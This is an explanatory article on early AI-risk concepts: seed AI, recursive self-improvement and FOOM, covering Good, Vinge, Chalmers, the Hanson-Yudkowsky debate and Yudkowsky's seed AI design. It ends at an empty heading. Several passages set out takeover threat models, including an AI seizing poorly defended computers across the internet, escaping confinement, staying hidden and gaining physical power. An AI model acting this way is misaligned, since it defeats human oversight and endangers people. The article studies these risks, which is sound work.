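# Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and FOOM in early AI risk writing

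## What did writers of the 2000s mean by seed AI, recursive self-improvement and FOOM?

Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and FOOM are terms from early arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence. Most of the writers who used them were associated with a small American nonprofit, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). They thought that a single AI program might some day begin to rewrite itself and go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone could react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias on 1 December 2008 that the development of AI was likely to bring "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point. He defined fast as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and FOOM as an AI much smarter than anything else around. He thought such an AI could soon deliver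 technology that humans would need decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule.

Yudkowsky was in the middle of a long argument with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts from both sides.

Yudkowsky's claim packs several others together, and a reader can believe some of them without the rest. Six are worth keeping apart:

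1. Recursion: the AI improves itself, and the improvements make it better at finding further ones.
2. Explosive growth: the improvements come faster and faster, and they carry the AI well past human level before they run out.
3. Speed: the decisive stretch takes weeks, days or hours.
4. Locality: the jump happens inside one project or system, while the rest of the economy stays roughly where it was.
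5. Lack of warning: outsiders see nothing alarming until it is too late to respond.
6. Power over the physical world: the AI can quickly turn its intelligence into factories, weapons or molecular machines.

### The vocabulary

In *Re: seed AI*, a November 1999 message to the extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The subscriber he was answering had seen the phrase months earlier on a philosophy list and had taken it for a flashy name for artificial life. The subscriber also asked how anyone would make a program "understand", and Yudkowsky referred him to a design document. The question was fair, because the definition depends on understanding. Many programs can overwrite their own files, but a seed AI has to identify which changes would make it think better.

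Recursive self-improvement is what a seed AI does. Yudkowsky illustrated it in 2008 with an AI that is asked to write a chess program. The AI may do the job well without becoming any smarter. But if it is asked for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and it uses such an algorithm itself, it can install the new one and start its next task, perhaps redesigning another part of itself, with a better memory. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the term this narrow. When people told him that humanity was already improving itself in the same way, he objected that farming and science had changed how people lived and what they knew, but not the circuitry of the brain.

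Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* further distinguishes a feedback loop that runs through software alone from loops that also involve chip technology and chip production. The loop that includes chip production is the slowest. The 2008 debate was mostly about the software loop.

The British mathematician I. J. Good had already named the result in 1965, calling the runaway growth he expected once machines design better machines an "intelligence explosion". FOOM meant roughly the same thing. In an essay that MIRI (2007) published, Yudkowsky used the word for a process like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. By late 2008 it usually also implied locality, with one system leaving all the others behind. Usage varied, though, and Yudkowsky himself spoke of a "collective FOOM"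 when he described a view he rejected.

Superintelligence means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in hours, days or weeks, while a soft takeoff takes years or decades.

"Singularity" is a looser term. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky distinguished the intelligence explosion from two other senses of the word. One was accelerating change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and smooth exponential curves. The other was the "event horizon", the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea that nobody can predict what happens once minds smarter than ours exist. Yudkowsky thought the strong versions of the three tended to contradict each other, since anyone who extrapolates today's curves to 2099 assumes both that the future is predictable and that smarter minds will not change the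 pace.

The two debaters also measured progress differently. Yudkowsky spoke of optimization power, a process's ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost certainly not produce anything that travels, so whoever designs a car has found one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that work. He could use this measure to compare natural selection, human engineers and a future AI. Hanson preferred economic measures. He divided history into growth modes, eras such as farming or industry in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, and asked what had happened when a faster mode replaced a slower one.

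A takeoff might be slowed by diminishing returns, which set in when each further improvement takes more effort than the last. It might be sped up by a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that an AI could use as soon as it learns how.

### Taking some parts and leaving others

Yudkowsky wrote that most of his critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

On 18 November 2008, Hanson listed the points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Neither figure came with a calculation, so they are best read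 as a rough measure of their disagreement. Hanson also thought that whole brain emulations, or ems, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, would probably come before hand-coded AI. He expected rapid growth in either case, but thought many parties would share it, because he read economic history as showing that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances.

On 3 December, Yudkowsky tried to describe explosive growth without locality, warning readers that he might be misrepresenting Hanson. In this scenario, a large population of specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills. No single AI is more competent than a human across the board, but the whole economy, including people, grows together with a much shorter doubling time. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, partly because he doubted that an AI could match human researchers in a field such as biology without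 a mind general enough to learn many other jobs. His 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on local and distributed explosions.

A non-local takeoff would be dangerous too. When Yudkowsky debated Hanson in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, he said in closing that even a non-local takeoff would leave behind people with biological brains, which nobody could upgrade.

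Recursion can also occur without explosive growth, as Yudkowsky himself acknowledged. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to its own code. It becomes perhaps 50% faster the first time and does not improve after that. He also did not think a hard takeoff depended on recursion alone. An AI that was improving itself only slowly might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and become much more capable by using the extra hardware, without any new insight into how to think.

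Speed was the most negotiable part of FOOM. Near the end of his published exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson summed up the claim as a single AI that grows "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky objected that programmers would first spend some number of years pushing the AI up to a critical point, and that the rapid growth would begin only then. On 11 December he added that a FOOM lasting two years would still be enough to support his argument.

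But two years is long enough for somebody to notice. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". So a slower takeoff comes without warning only if the AI or its makers can keep it secret, which depends more on people and institutions than on the nature of minds. Hanson emphasized secrecy when he described the position he was attacking in 2013, writing of a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement that could become able to take over the world in, for example, a weekend.

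Hanson and Yudkowsky had discussed physical power on 2 December, in the comments under Hanson's post about manufacturing. Hanson found it extreme to suppose that a week-old AI, which had done nothing visible except order a few proteins by mail, would know enough to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued that ribosomes, the structures in living cells that assemble proteins, are already reasonably general molecular factories and can replicate. Someone could accept all of Yudkowsky's claims about software and still think he was wrong about the biochemistry, or could think that an AI would take decades to develop but might still end up with that kind of power.

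### The people and the places

Good and Vinge supplied the older ideas. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

The next group worked mostly online. Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity". He asked what would happen to the eighteen-month doubling of computing power once computers did the research. In 2008 he called this "horrifyingly naive", but he kept the idea of a feedback loop. He argued on the extropians list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would lift the ordinary limits on human life and intelligence. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", began in February 2000 as a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to human survival.

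That July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI, the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to see a problem in aligning such an AI with humane values. The institute then shifted most of its research to that problem, and today it calls for a halt to AI development.

At first, seed AI was a goal as well as a danger. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. The institute began work on Flare, a programming language for this purpose, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

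Hanson, who had spent nine years as a computer researcher, started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became his co-blogger. Hanson was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought many of these arguments to far more readers. Hanson returned to the dispute that same year, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an overview page on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias.

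| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Good publishes his paper on the "intelligence explosion" |
| 1993 | Vinge presents "The Coming Technological Singularity" |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky writes the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" (18 November) |
| 1998 | Yudkowsky publishes the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky defines "seed AI" on the extropians list (November) |
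| 2000 | The SL4 list opens (6 February); Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute (27 July) |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* (15 June) |
| 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias (November) |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky exchange first posts on the subject in June and hold their main debate in November and December |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong (February) |
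| 2011 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in person at Jane Street Capital (June) |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI (30 January) and publishes the debate as an ebook (September) |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; Hanson writes again on the debate |

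## What did I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge argue?

Most of the later writing about seed AI goes back to one paragraph by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. The paragraph comes near the start of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper that is mostly about memory, meaning and the brain. With the steps numbered, and with one that Good left implicit written out (the fourth), the argument goes like this:

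1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
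6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### Testing the steps

Good's argument begins with a machine that, by definition, already far outclasses everyone, so he needed a separate reason to think that people could build one. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

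He gave no calculation for that. The nearest thing to one is in an essay he had published three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he pointed out that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the hard part should be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby might then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. In a footnote he added that human heads may be about as large as they can get without making people top-heavy. If so, human intelligence is limited partly by anatomy, which wouldn't constrain a machine. This is a decent reason to doubt that humans sit at a natural ceiling, but much weaker evidence about cost, because the time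 evolution took to produce something is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it.

The second step, that designing a machine is intellectual work, is hard to deny. But building and testing a machine also take factories, materials and time, and Good's definition covers only the thinking.

The third step is stronger than it looks. People would presumably have built the first ultraintelligent machine as well as they could, so a designer far better than any of them ought to be able to improve on it. But Good compared the machine with "any man", and large teams design computers. A machine that is better than every individual engineer might still not be better than ten thousand of them working together.

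At the fourth step, the second machine has to improve on the work of an ultraintelligent designer. The definition no longer guarantees that it can, because the definition only requires a machine to be better than humans. The second machine is probably a better designer than its predecessor, but it also faces a harder problem, because its predecessor has already made the easier improvements. Good's premises allow the difficulty to rise faster than the ability, in which case each gain will be smaller than the last and the process may level off not far above where it began.

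Even then, the fifth step is partly true. Human intelligence is "left far behind" as soon as the first ultraintelligent machine exists, because such a machine is by definition far more intelligent than any human. An intelligence explosion would also keep widening the gap.

In his 1962 essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he considered it "odds on" that it didn't. In the same footnote as his remark about the size of heads, he suggested that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can when they grow too big. An editor of the volume added a bracketed comment at the end that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. These are early versions of the worry about diminishing returns,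 but the famous paragraph includes none of them.

That paragraph also gives no timescale. The 1962 essay comes closer, since it predicted "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine and defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had developed before. But a month is much longer than the hours or days of a hard takeoff, and the essay described strides in science without estimating how quickly the machines themselves would improve.

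In 1962 Good imagined that the first two machines might be built in America and Russia, and that they would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge into one. He thought that there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. His single machine would therefore result from a merger and a political arrangement. He did not say that one machine would leave all the others behind, as happens in FOOM.

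Good mostly described machines that design their successors, whereas a seed AI rewrites itself. He came closest to the later idea when discussing a story about a machine that refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He was describing self-improvement through more hardware and did not mention source code.

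### What else Good believed

Good had the idea before 1965, and he cited his own 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree as an earlier source for it. He stated it in full in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could put it to work on designing a better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

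In the same lecture, which he gave at IBM in December 1958, Good defined learning in a way that anticipates recursive self-improvement. He proposed that an organisation learns if it changes its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method it uses to make those changes is also a procedure, of "type II", which the organisation might learn to improve as well, and so on upwards.

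The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good didn't say much about why. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from James Barrat's book on AI risk, suggests that Good had in mind problems he thought only better thinking could solve, such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world, which an economist had estimated at 100,000 million pounds or more. He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

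Good's condition that the machine be docile is awkward for the same reason. He expected people to learn from the machine how to control it. This works only if the machine is already inclined to give honest advice, so people would have to solve a good part of the control problem before switching it on.

Good also wrote in his conclusions that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed that it would happen in 1978, but nobody had built one by either date.

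The design he had in mind owed a lot to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for up to about half a second. Good added smaller, more tightly connected groups, which he called subassemblies. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Two thoughts are linked if their assemblies share subassemblies, so the subassemblies still active from several recent thoughts can together set off a new one. Good used this to explain how people recall a word from a few clues, a skill he considered close to magical and thought a machine would need.

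Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain an artificial neural network with millions of units working in parallel, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. It would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, and would have to be very good at ordinary language. He thought the network might pick up the meanings of words without anyone first solving all the problems of semantics. This design is closer to the way people build AI systems now than to the hand-designed seed AI of the early Singularity Institute. But the explosion argument doesn't depend on the first machine's design. Good wrote that the later machines would all have ultraintelligent designers, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

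Good became much gloomier late in life. After he died in 2009, his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The New Statesman (2023) quotes a third-person autobiographical fragment from 1998 in which Good says he now suspects that "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings. In the quoted passage, he doesn't withdraw the argument for an explosion, but he no longer expects the machines to be docile.

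### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge presented his own version in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA sponsored. The essay, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), gives four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

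- People may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as superhuman entities.
- The connection between people and computers may become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect.

The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. So Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

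Only one of the four routes involves the kind of AI project that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about. Vinge thought "intelligence amplification", his name for improving people and their tools, was very likely an easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in producing the human brain. In another route, a computer network and its millions of users together become a superhuman intelligence, which is nearly the opposite of a local jump.

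Vinge argued that the change would be fast. Animals can adapt and invent, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run the experiment in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from other animals. He expected the change to come perhaps "in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, or even a day or two later. He also expected it to be a surprise, possibly even to the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

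The hard takeoff's short timescale and lack of warning first appear here, but Vinge didn't derive either. His comparison makes it plausible that a new kind of mind could greatly speed up progress. It doesn't establish whether the speed-up would take a week or fifty years, and it leaves out experiments that nobody can run in their head, such as testing whether a new chip works.

Vinge was most famous for the idea that prediction fails beyond a certain point, which he called the Singularity. He reasoned that all our models of progress describe a world in which humans do the inventing. Once something more intelligent takes over, those models no longer apply, and a forecaster would need to know what a better mind would think of. As early evidence, he cited science-fiction writers, who were finding an "opaque wall" across the near future. He said he could describe the period beyond it only by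 analogy.

Vinge didn't hold strictly to his claim that we can't see past the Singularity. He predicted that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did, and argued that within some years of their own time they would surely find a way out. He also predicted that governments could not prevent the Singularity, even if they were terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban would only let somebody else get there first. He expected the same competition to defeat any built-in rules, since a machine with strict enough rules would be less capable than one without. Whether or not these arguments are right, they are predictions about how superhuman minds and the people around them would behave.

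The prison example involves only what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight. This weakens, or at least limits, his own case for speed. If faster thinking doesn't by itself produce better thinking, faster hardware may not be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

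Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants had agreed with an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the brain could be as much as ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the day. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that further improvements required. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would "wake up", and step 3 of Good's argument would never begin.

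### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument and made its missing steps explicit. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for artificial intelligence more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long.

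Chalmers qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought that years might also be reasonable for the later steps, but his argument doesn't require that speed. Like Good's argument, it also doesn't depend on a single project winning.

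The second premise addresses the same step as Good's remark about double the cost. Chalmers argued that people will probably produce AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible in this sense, whereas writing programs or training machines may well be. This answers Bowden's joke better than Good did, though it depends on how the first AI is produced.

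For the third premise, Chalmers spelled out the "and so on". He assumed that every system in the series can create another that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeds its creator. If so, a long enough series will reach any level of intelligence, including AI++. Without this minimum increase, each machine could be smarter than the last while the whole series stayed below some limit.

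Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had assumed something like this without stating it. Chalmers also showed how the thesis might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after that. If the halving continues, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, which would produce a superhuman machine but not an intelligence explosion.

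Chalmers thought the proportionality thesis was more likely to underestimate gains in design ability than to overestimate them. He argued that small differences in design ability between people seem to make large differences to what they produce, and he compared Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing of importance. But Turing was working when the field was new and large discoveries remained. The thesis requires gains in ability to keep pace with the difficulty of a problem on which earlier machines have already made the easy improvements, and comparing two people at one moment gives no reason to expect that.

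Chalmers listed other obstacles too. Intelligence may have an upper limit not far above the human level, or humans may fall just short of the level at which the process takes off. Returns may diminish. The ability to design better systems might grow without improving the other abilities people care about, since "intelligence" may not be one quantity. Finally, systems may be able to create better successors but never do it, because something prevents them or because they (or we) don't want to. Chalmers considered this last kind of obstacle, especially the lack of motivation, more serious than any limit on capacity.

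The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published his paper, printed a large set of replies in 2012. In one of them, *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a whole society of simulated minds moves to ever faster hardware, outsiders will see it speed up. But its members will notice nothing unusual, because their world speeds up along with their thoughts and none of them has become any cleverer. Vinge had made a similar point with his example of a dog's mind, which would not gain human insight by running faster.

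## How was a seed AI supposed to work?

Yudkowsky worked on the design for about four years and rewrote it several times. In a message headed *SITE* (1998), he told the extropians list about a half-finished draft called "Coding a Transhuman AI". Max More, a leading extropian, had disputed that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond the human level. In response, Yudkowsky tried to set out every principle that would affect what a human-level AI did next, and realised that this should probably be a separate page.

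In November 1999 Yudkowsky told the same list that a seed AI would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. The second isn't much of a limit, since an AI with nanotechnology could presumably build itself better hardware. Yudkowsky did not mention that diminishing returns might stop the AI sooner. He also wrote that he wasn't worried about a seed AI becoming a "nemesis of humanity".

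Yudkowsky's next *SITE* message (2000) announced version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He followed it with "General Intelligence and Seed AI" in 2001, then reworked the theory for an academic book in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002).

### Five levels

Yudkowsky thought that earlier AI researchers had suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He expected a mind to need many specialised parts that depend on one another. In the 2002 paper he arranged them in five levels, each resting on the one below:

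1. Code consists of the programs and data structures that programmers write. Neurons play the same role in people.
2. Sensory modalities are systems such as vision, which pick out simple features like edges and then more elaborate ones. They also have to run in reverse, so that the AI can form mental images. Yudkowsky advised against copying the human senses. He preferred to raise the AI in virtual environments and to design senses that fitted them.
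3. Concepts are reusable patterns that the AI abstracts from experience. Someone with the concept "red" can recognise red things and can also imagine red grass.
4. Thoughts are temporary arrangements of concepts, much like sentences, that build up or alter a mental image.
5. Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

To show how much the middle levels do, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He pictured a glass pyramid with smoothed edges, and estimated that this took less than a second. In that time his mind applied "triangular" to the bulb's shape and not its colour, turned a flat triangle into a solid, and rounded off the edges because sharp glass cuts people. A program that stores "triangular" and "light bulb" only as labels in a network of other labels can't do any of this, because the labels contain nothing to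 combine.

Yudkowsky made the same point with a story about arithmetic. In it, researchers who don't know how a computer adds try to reproduce addition by storing every sum as a separate fact. For 32-bit numbers, they need about eighteen billion billion entries, while a circuit that works on the digits doesn't need to store any sums. He believed that much of AI's trouble with common sense came from a similar mistake, although he conceded that the comparison didn't prove it.

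The third level, concepts, was probably the hardest. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would need a way of representing concepts that could match them to images and impose them on images, let them combine as in the light bulb example, and let the AI learn new ones from experience without an impossible amount of computing. He thought that doing all three at once multiplied the difficulties instead of adding them. At the end of the paper he admitted that his account was "descriptive" and not "constructive". It described which parts a mind needs, but a programmer could not have built a mind from it.

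### A sense for code

The theory so far would apply to any general intelligence, whether or not it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky's distinctive proposal was to give the AI a sense for program code, comparable to sight, which he called a "codic cortex" or "codic modality". He compared human programmers to blind painters who place one pixel at a time, because they have to work out what a program does by reasoning.

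*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described an AI with a sense for code and contrasted it with a person reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The person works out what each line should do and builds up an argument that the whole program will play the game. Unless the program is very small, the person soon loses track of the code and starts to reason about what it is meant to do. The AI would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. If a line used a memory address without first checking that the address pointed to anything, the AI would notice this as directly as an eye notices an edge. Yudkowsky suggested that one way to give an AI this sense was to run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and gather statistics on what it did.

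The sense would only let the AI perceive code. Writing a program would still take concepts and deliberation, just as designing a building takes more than good eyesight.

Hal Finney, another subscriber, complained that the document did not make clear what the coding cortex would do, or how powerful or intelligent it was meant to be. Billy Brown replied that an AI without a coding cortex would have to program as people do, thinking consciously about every step and seeing only indirectly what the machine was doing. That explains what the cortex would save the AI from, but not how much better the AI's programs would be. The sampling method could also miss rare errors, which are often the ones that matter, because two routines can give the same results on eleven hundred inputs and differ on the next one.

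Proposals for how a seed AI would work differed considerably. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that an AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. Self-improvement could then become important while the AI was still less capable than its makers in most respects.

He listed other advantages that an artificial mind might have over a brain:

- Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in under a second takes fewer than 200 steps in a row. The chips of 2002 could execute billions.
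- An AI could add hardware. The front of the brain grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, during some five million years of human evolution. Computing power was doubling every eighteen months, and Yudkowsky worked out that it would grow by the same factor in 3.9 years.
- It could observe and change processes that people cannot, such as how it forms memories.
- AIs could share memories and skills directly, and a project might prefer to run one large mind instead of many small ones.
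- Designers can make two changes that are harmful separately and useful together. Evolution can hardly ever do this.

Yudkowsky granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. He also credited people with about a hundred trillion synapses working in parallel, and with being "proven software". He warned that the familiar strengths of computer programs, such as not getting bored, wouldn't automatically carry over to a real AI, any more than a person has the characteristics of an amoeba. Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* argues that any intelligent mind will almost certainly be able to get bored, and will build something to do its repetitive work, as people do when they form habits.

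### Replacing a memory algorithm

Yudkowsky's 2008 example of an AI that installs a better memory algorithm is easier to follow with details added from the 2002 paper. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose an AI has a million memories. Whenever it thinks about something, it compares the current image with every memory and picks the closest matches. Yudkowsky thought the brain might do something like this, with all the comparisons happening at once, because neurons are too slow for a cleverer method. A computer with far fewer processors has to make most of the comparisons one after another, which takes a long time.

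The AI first has to notice the problem by measuring how quickly its memory responds and how useful the results are, then trace the delay to a particular piece of code. Next it has to invent an alternative. Yudkowsky's candidate was "fuzzy hashing", a calculation that sorts memories into bins so that similar ones usually land in the same bin. If a million memories are divided equally among 10,000 bins, each bin holds 100. To recall something, the AI calculates which bin to use and searches only that one. If the calculation takes as long as 900 comparisons, each recall takes the equivalent of 1,000 comparisons instead of a million.

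Next the AI has to test the new method for more than speed. Some related memories will land in different bins, so the AI will miss connections that a person would find obvious. Yudkowsky expected this loss and suggested that the AI might make up for it with longer chains of reasoning. If the AI decides that the faster memory is worth the loss, it installs the new code.

At this point the AI has become partly responsible for its own design, which Yudkowsky called "self-encapsulation". If the programmers later make it more intelligent in some other way, it may be able to improve the memory system again. But he cautioned that a second round of improvement doesn't guarantee a third, and that while the AI has redesigned only a few small components, the extra gains will probably be small compared with what the programmers achieve.

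The gain also depends on what was limiting the AI. If it spends half of its time searching its memory, even an instant search would make it only twice as fast overall. The extra speed wouldn't necessarily give it better ideas about what to redesign next.

### From programmers to the AI

An AI that can replace its memory algorithm is already fairly advanced on the scales in Yudkowsky's 2002 paper. He divided a seed AI's development into "epochs", and used separate scales for how well the AI understands code, what its self-improvement can achieve, and who does most of the improving. The table shows the three scales side by side, but an AI needn't move along all of them at the same rate.

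| Epoch | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The AI changes code but not the underlying algorithm, like an optimizing compiler | It applies a fixed set of routines until they run out | It adds nothing to what programmers get from an ordinary compiler |
| Second | It changes algorithms to suit simple beliefs about what they are for | More computing power finds more improvements, but at exponentially rising cost | It improves a handful of components |
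| Third | It can invent and test new algorithms by measuring how useful they are to its thinking | It usually has more improvements in view, but only programmers open up new kinds | It may do a significant share of the work, but the programmers' creativity drives progress |
| Fourth | It understands how its code produces intelligence and can add new processes of its own | It sometimes becomes smart enough to see new kinds of improvement | It makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better or faster at it |

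An AI could reach an epoch and still do poorly at it. For example, an AI in the third epoch of understanding could invent algorithms, but they might all be worse than the ones it already had.

Yudkowsky distinguished "tool-level", "prehuman" and "infrahuman" AI on a separate scale for overall intelligence. Infrahuman AI has the same basic character as human intelligence but is substantially weaker. He thought a fair test for it was whether people who talked to it recognised that they were talking to a mind.

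All four scales stop short of human equality. Yudkowsky left the later epochs off because AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo, but he described them a few paragraphs later. The AI's contribution would catch up with the programmers' and then overtake it. Finally, the AI would reach "open-ended" self-improvement, where each set of improvements makes it intelligent enough to find the next set without human help. Until then, the cycle he described in 1999 depends on people to keep it going.

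This is much more cautious than the popular idea of a program that starts out stupid and rewrites itself into a genius. Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", and that a project couldn't rely on bootstrapping from an unintelligent core. He allowed that such bootstrapping might be possible in theory, since evolution had produced general intelligence without having any itself.

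In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it improve itself, and 10% into making it Friendly. He didn't explain the figures, but the small share for self-improvement fits the design, because a generally intelligent AI with a sense for code would already have most of what it needed to work on itself. The institute soon shifted most of its research to Friendliness, which is harder to reconcile with the 10% estimate.

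### The plan to build one

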